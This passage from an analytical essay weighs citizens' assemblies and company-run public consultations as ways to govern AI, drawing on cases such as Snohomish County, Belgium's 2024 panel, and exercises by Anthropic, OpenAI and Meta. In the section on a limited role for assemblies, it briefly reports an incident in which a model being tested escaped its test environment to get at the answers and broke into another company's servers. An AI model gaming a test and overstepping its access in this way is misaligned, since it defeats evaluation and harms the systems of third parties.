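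**The companies do not have to act on the public's advice.** Landemore's constitution wouldn't bind them either, though she wants governments and the UN to commit to acting on the results of the third tier. Vilnius and Esch also asked their assemblies only for advice, but residents can vote out a city government that ignores an assembly, and a chatbot's users have no such power over its maker.

The process falls short of established standards. The faults Chwalisz listed were digital-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people who know little about AI, and unclear effects on decisions. The first tier would have several of these by design, because it would be online and would reach mainly people who already use AI. The OECD principles also call for a team at arm's length from the authority that commissions the process, but the first tier has no such team.

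Chwalisz asked whether such exercises could ever be "genuine democratic oversight", or whether companies use them to gain legitimacy. She still called them building blocks for something better. Landemore also regards the company stage as a beginning, but they differ on whether it is safe to begin there. Once the companies have published a global constitution with hundreds of millions of contributors, governments may see little need to pay for the slower tiers.

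In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", which make decisions on behalf of other people, from "agents of democracy", which only strengthen values such as openness and accountability. To become a democratic agent, an organisation needs authorisation, either directly from voters or from a body that voters have authorised. AI companies have neither, so a well-run consultation could make a company more open but would not entitle it to decide for its users.

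Companies might reply that they are making these decisions anyway. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials make them without any political accountability, but also sees a chance for companies to honour their stated commitment to democratic governance. Until a public authority takes over, consulting the public is better than deciding without it. This argument supports consultations as a temporary measure, which is compatible with Chwalisz's position.

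### A limited role for assemblies

A third view is that citizens' assemblies should do only some of the work of governing AI. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often group as "AI governance". An incident that Tang (2026) describes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* can serve as an example. A model being tested at OpenAI escaped from its test environment to get at the answers and broke into another AI company's servers.

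- **Stating values.** Before any incident, an assembly could decide how much risk of this kind society should accept in return for more capable models. Xiyue considers assemblies "exceptionally well suited" to this.
- **Diagnosing an incident.** Specialists would find out how the model escaped. They need to work quickly, and sharing the details with dozens of people could help somebody repeat the attack.
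- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials would decide whether to shut systems down, within limits that an assembly had set in advance.
- **Reviewing what happened.** Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether the company and the officials had acted within those limits.

An assembly that meets before and after an emergency can take months without delaying anyone, which answers the complaint that assemblies are too slow.

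DemocracyNext has not replied to this argument, but much of it fits the organisation's position. Chwalisz ended her address by saying that experts can tell people what is possible, but that public deliberation is needed to work out what is desirable. She does not propose that an assembly investigate a cyberattack.

Two disagreements would probably remain. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* page says that ordinary people should shape the "ongoing development and deployment" of AI, which suggests more continuous involvement than a statement beforehand and a review afterwards. Values stated in advance can also be hard to apply. An assembly might say that companies must not take "unreasonable" risks in testing, and leave specialists to decide what is unreasonable. Based on its principles, DemocracyNext could answer that a permanent assembly should regularly revisit the limits and make them more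 precise as new cases arise.

To judge in the review whether OpenAI had acted properly, members would need to know what its staff knew at the time, and some of that evidence might be confidential or dangerous. Xiyue raises this difficulty only for the diagnosis. Courts sometimes hear such evidence in closed sessions. An assembly could do the same, but the public would then have to trust conclusions based on evidence it could not see.

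### Sceptics of deliberation on AI

Other critics doubt that deliberation is what AI governance needs. None of those discussed here criticises DemocracyNext by name. Most write about company projects or assemblies in general. The Odyssean Institute, one of the harshest critics, lists DemocracyNext's paper on AI localism as background reading.

**Deliberation can distract from regulation.** An article in Democracy Technologies made this argument in 2023, when OpenAI offered grants for experiments in "democratic inputs" to AI. OpenAI called such efforts "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, but it had also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. The questions it suggested for the experiments left out the subjects it was most criticised for, such as copyright and the resources its models consume. The article calls the programme a new form of lobbying and compares it to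 an oil company paying for a public process on the rules for oil.

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of combining expert advice with citizen deliberation, similarly argued that such projects are closer to market research than to democracy, because the company keeps all the power and learns what its customers want.

DemocracyNext agrees about the conflict of interest, and its model avoids it because a public authority would normally commission the assembly. But a government can use an assembly to postpone a decision, or to approve one it has already made, as some participants in Vilnius suspected. Judging by its principles, DemocracyNext would ask the authority to promise a public response by a fixed date. Both critics show that the companies have a motive to delay laws, but neither shows that a consultation has delayed one.

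A sceptic might argue that governments could simply act on opinion polls. In five American polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix. But polls give only broad indications of what people would accept, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. These answers don't specify which systems should slow down, who should enforce it or what trade-offs would be acceptable. An assembly could work through those questions, preferably while lawmakers are already drafting rules.

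**Some critics think there are better ways to make AI governance democratic.** The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, calls wider participation in AI "resource intensive" and "morally myopic". He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that already make and apply rules. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, questions researchers' attention to lotteries and deliberation, and recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour instead. A trade union, for example, can keep pressing for a rule on AI for years after a one-off assembly has disbanded.

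DemocracyNext's principles suggest an answer to both. A permanent assembly could be attached to an existing regulator and would outlast any single group of members. It could not strike like a union or win votes like a party, so it would still need allies that can.

**A few people chosen by lot have no authority over everybody else.** The philosopher Cristina Lafont develops this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Citizens who were not selected did not choose the members and cannot remove them. If the assembly's decisions were binding, these citizens would have to obey people whose reasoning they had no part in. Choosing members who resemble the population does not solve this, because learning and discussion then change the members' views but not the rest of the public's. The better the deliberation works, the less the members' final views may match those of the people they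 are supposed to represent. Lafont would still use assemblies to inform and challenge public debate, but not to replace it.

DemocracyNext's argument about rotation, from its *AI governance* page, partly answers this, but few people would ever get a turn. If Vilnius drew 40 new members every year, it would need about 15,000 years to give each of its 600,000 inhabitants one turn, and a global assembly would need far longer. Rotation is fair because it gives people an equal chance of serving, but having that chance doesn't mean they consent to the decisions of those who are chosen.

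The mandate is a better answer, although DemocracyNext has not presented it as a reply to Lafont. In Vilnius, the assembly advised and the elected city government decided, so residents who disagreed could still hold that government responsible. This also meets Erman and Furendal's condition, because the assembly got its task from a body that voters had authorised. The answer becomes weaker as assemblies gain power. It would not cover a fourth branch of the EU that shared power with elected institutions, unless voters or their representatives had first agreed to create it. It also fits poorly with Landemore and Tang's global witness, whose credibility is supposed to come mainly from its independence from governments.

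A referendum would let the whole electorate decide on proposals from a citizens' assembly. Landemore and colleagues cite the Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion, whose proposals voters approved in referendums that changed the constitution. A country, or a city with the power to call a local vote, could decide a question about AI in the same way. But there is no world electorate to vote on a global assembly's proposals.

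## Where the views part, and what assemblies and consultations have shown

Supporters and critics of public deliberation on AI disagree partly about facts. They make different predictions about whether residents can write workable rules, whether authorities and companies will act on them, and whether a method that takes months can keep up with AI. A handful of cases offer some evidence, though several are not about AI.

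### Can residents chosen by lottery write usable AI policy?

A county in the United States and the Belgian government have both asked residents chosen by lottery about AI.

| | Snohomish County, Washington State, 2026 | Belgium, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Civic Genius, a non-profit programme, with the county council's backing | The foreign ministry, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU |
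| Members | 40 drawn, 32 came on the first day, 29 finished | 60 |
| Length | Three weekends in May and June | Three weekends from February to April |
| Question | How should the county use AI? | How should AI develop in Europe? |
| Result | 35 recommendations | Nine key messages |

Snohomish County has about 870,000 people and is part of metropolitan Seattle. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), its council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold a "civic assembly", the usual American name for a citizens' assembly. Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations and had about 250 more delivered by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Five foundations funded the project, and each member was paid $500 for about 40 hours of work.

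The members questioned academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a system that suggests questions to 911 operators. Some had not known about any of these tools. One asked why they were there if the county had already gone ahead, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

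Each recommendation needed 80% of the votes. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed, as Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reported. Among other things, the members want the county to:

- tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system
- have an employee check any automated result that harms a resident, and offer a way to appeal
- audit each system as often as its level of risk requires
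- set up a "human oversight board" of independent experts, residents and county staff

A proposal that AI should help employees but not replace whole departments got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it fell one vote short.

The council could turn some of these recommendations into law almost as they stand, such as the duty to tell residents about AI. Others leave difficult decisions open. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem, but somebody still has to decide when it is. One group of members wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. The right limit surely depends on the system, since a mistake in a draft email matters less than one in an emergency call. The oversight board would deal with such details by classifying each system by risk.

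The Snohomish assembly might have written more precise rules with help from the people who run these systems. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nate Nehring, one of the two councillors who sponsored the project, had suggested sending people from the IT department. Several members regretted that they could not question county staff. In Vilnius, municipal managers commented on every draft.

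Some members found the question too narrow. Jessica Rhodes told KNKX that facilitators were "very dismissive" when people brought up the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the organisers added to the report as an appendix after some argument. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that facilitators had to keep to what the county controls.

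Most accounts of the assembly come from people who had some part in it. KNKX's reporter spoke to the members about his earlier articles on local governments' use of ChatGPT. Barrett and Greene wrote their article in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly. FIDE North America, which specialises in citizens' assemblies, agreed to evaluate the process but also advised on its design, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*.

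Belgium's panel had a more critical audience. Two researchers at Brussels universities attended all three weekends, and their peer-reviewed study accuses the organisers of "citizenwashing", which means using a show of public participation to win approval for policies that the authorities already favour. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, point to several choices by the organisers:

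- They gave members no briefing material at the start. Their list of suggested books and films included works by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division.
- They invited more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, but no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups.
- They changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend because they thought members had become too negative about AI.

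In its final texts, the panel called for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business, and said little about social or environmental harm. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mainly lent support to existing EU policy, which technology companies had lobbied to shape.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, by contrast, said there was "still some distance" between the members' concerns and the EU's AI Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. Organisers who wanted only an endorsement would have had little reason to publicise this. Petit and Oleart also could not follow the Dutch-speaking groups, and nobody knows what the members would have written after hearing different speakers. But changing the speakers because of the members' opinions is a serious fault in any assembly, whatever its effect.

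The Belgian case provides less evidence of residents' ability to write policy, because the organisers asked for broad "visions" instead of specific measures. The Snohomish case suggests that residents can write sensible rules for how a local government uses AI, at least in outline. Neither group had to write rules for how companies train or test their models.

### Does anyone act on the results, and does the level matter?

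Snohomish's members presented their report to the county council in July 2026, and the council recognised their work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Organisers expected the council to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would and wouldn't adopt, and why. Jared Mead, the other councillor behind the project, thought the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but said he would be disappointed if it just filed the report away. When the think tank New America announced a discussion of the assembly for 2 November, it described the recommendations but mentioned no county law based on them.

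In Belgium, a foreign ministry official promised to pass the panel's work on to politicians. Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, says in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the results would help inform the European Commission's AI strategy. Neither the promise nor this statement committed anyone to a particular response.

Verhulst and Chwalisz expect assemblies to achieve more at the local level, and their main cautionary example is the Global Assembly on the climate crisis. A coalition of civil society groups convened it online in 2021, with 100 people drawn by lottery from around the world. The organisers presented the members' declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. It contains seven one-sentence statements, one of which calls on all governments and people to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. Verhulst and Chwalisz call such recommendations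 "overly broad" and find it hard to point to any concrete impact beyond the participants' experience.

Democracy International, which campaigns for global assemblies, cites the same event as proof that global deliberation is possible. Both sides may be right, because people from many countries can deliberate together, but no government had promised to do anything with the result of this event.

Paris is the strongest example of an assembly that changed the law, though its subject was homelessness, not AI. In July 2024 the city council adopted a bill that the city's permanent assembly had drafted. Chwalisz's *From Recommendations to Implementation* describes how the members began with 43 ideas and went through them in three workshops with politicians and civil servants, who told them what the city was already doing and what it could not do. Together they reduced the list to 20 measures and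 agreed on the exact wording. The members approved the bill unanimously before the council voted on it.

The assembly has been written into the council's rules since 2021, so it did not depend on one politician's promise. But Chwalisz says she helped design it, so she is not a neutral judge of its success. The city promised to review progress after a year, and only that kind of review can show whether the bill helped homeless people.

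In Ostbelgien, where assemblies have not dealt with AI either, the standing Citizens' Council chooses the subjects and the temporary assemblies write the recommendations. The first assembly discussed the care of sick and elderly people. Parliament has to discuss the recommendations with the members in public and explain any rejections. This gives residents more control over the agenda than they had in Snohomish, where the council had chosen the subject, but parliament still makes the final decision.

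The Paris and Ostbelgien assemblies are more local than the Global Assembly. Each also has an authority that can act on its recommendations, a permanent place in that authority's procedures, and politicians who are required to respond. The Global Assembly had none of these, so comparing it with the other two can't show which matters most.

The European Commission's panel on virtual worlds suggests that backing from a powerful authority does not guarantee an assembly influence over policy. In 2023 the Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends, and they made 23 recommendations. The policy it published a few months later acknowledged the panel, but according to Petit and Oleart, the Commission cited the recommendations mainly where they supported its own arguments. In setting the panel's question, the Commission had also assumed that virtual worlds should be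 developed. If DemocracyNext gets the EU-level assemblies on AI that it wants, their effect will depend on who sets the question and on whether the Commission has to explain why it rejects a recommendation.

In one local case that does concern AI, the London borough of Camden used panels of residents to write a charter on how the council handles data. The residents discussed examples including planned uses of AI, and their principles now guide all the council's use of AI, according to The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025). This supports Verhulst and Chwalisz's claim that local deliberation can shape policy. However, Verhulst co-founded The GovLab, and the charter's principles, such as transparency and accountability, are fairly general too.

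### Do company-run consultations change what companies do?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for the company's model, Claude. Stilgoe's *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* describes how participants voted online on statements such as "AI should be interesting" and could add their own. They did not discuss the statements with one another, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to an assembly. Anthropic used the results to adjust a version of Claude, which then appeared less biased in standard tests.

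The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for training its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which its staff wrote after asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. The company did not present this document as the result of a public vote.

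OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting the public's views. The teams found that people's opinions often changed, and that people with little access to technology were hard to reach. OpenAI then set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, compared their views with its rules for how models should behave, and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

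Meta's exercise came closest to deliberation. In 2023 the company and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed chatbots in small online groups and answered the same questions before and afterwards. Most accepted that a chatbot could use their past conversations or behave like a human, as long as it told users. Meta held another forum, on AI agents, in 2024, but it is difficult to trace specific changes in its products to either event.

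These companies have therefore used public input to adjust how their models behave, and OpenAI's changes show that such input can serve as more than publicity. But the exercises also bear out Chwalisz's objection that companies set the agenda. Stilgoe observes that the companies are interested in "questions of design, not regulation". None of the exercises let the public decide whether a company should release a model or how quickly it should develop the next one. This record is only mildly encouraging for Landemore's plan to start with the companies.

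### Is an assembly fast enough?

DemocracyNext itself calls assemblies and similar processes "slow, and hard to scale". The leading AI developers now release new models every few months. Several came out between July 2025, when Snohomish's council voted for an assembly, and July 2026, when it received the report.

The deliberation took only five weeks of that year, from the members' first meeting on 2 May to their vote on 6 and 7 June. After the council's vote, the organisers had spent almost ten months preparing the event and recruiting members. A permanent assembly could avoid much of this delay.

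An assembly also has to meet at the right time. Belgium's panel needed only eight weeks, but it began eleven weeks after the EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act, too late to influence the main negotiations. It could still comment on the law. The organisers also hoped to inform the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which European leaders adopted about two months after the panel finished.

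Speed matters less for standing rules, such as a resident's right to know when a chatbot is answering or to appeal against an automated decision, because these do not depend on which model the county uses. Snohomish's members mostly wrote rules of this kind and left the assessment of individual systems to the proposed oversight board. Camden's charter provides for residents' panels to revise it periodically, so its principles can change as the technology does.

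Urgent decisions need a faster procedure than an assembly. In June 2026, the same month that the Snohomish assembly finished, the county council approved an emergency pause on new data centres, which will last at least six months while the council works out permanent rules (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). An assembly could not have made that decision in time, but one might help to write the permanent rules, since the county's last assembly took less than five months from the planned posting of the invitations to the final report. The council would have to commission it almost immediately. This time, the members could discuss the environmental questions that the last assembly's organisers kept to an appendix.
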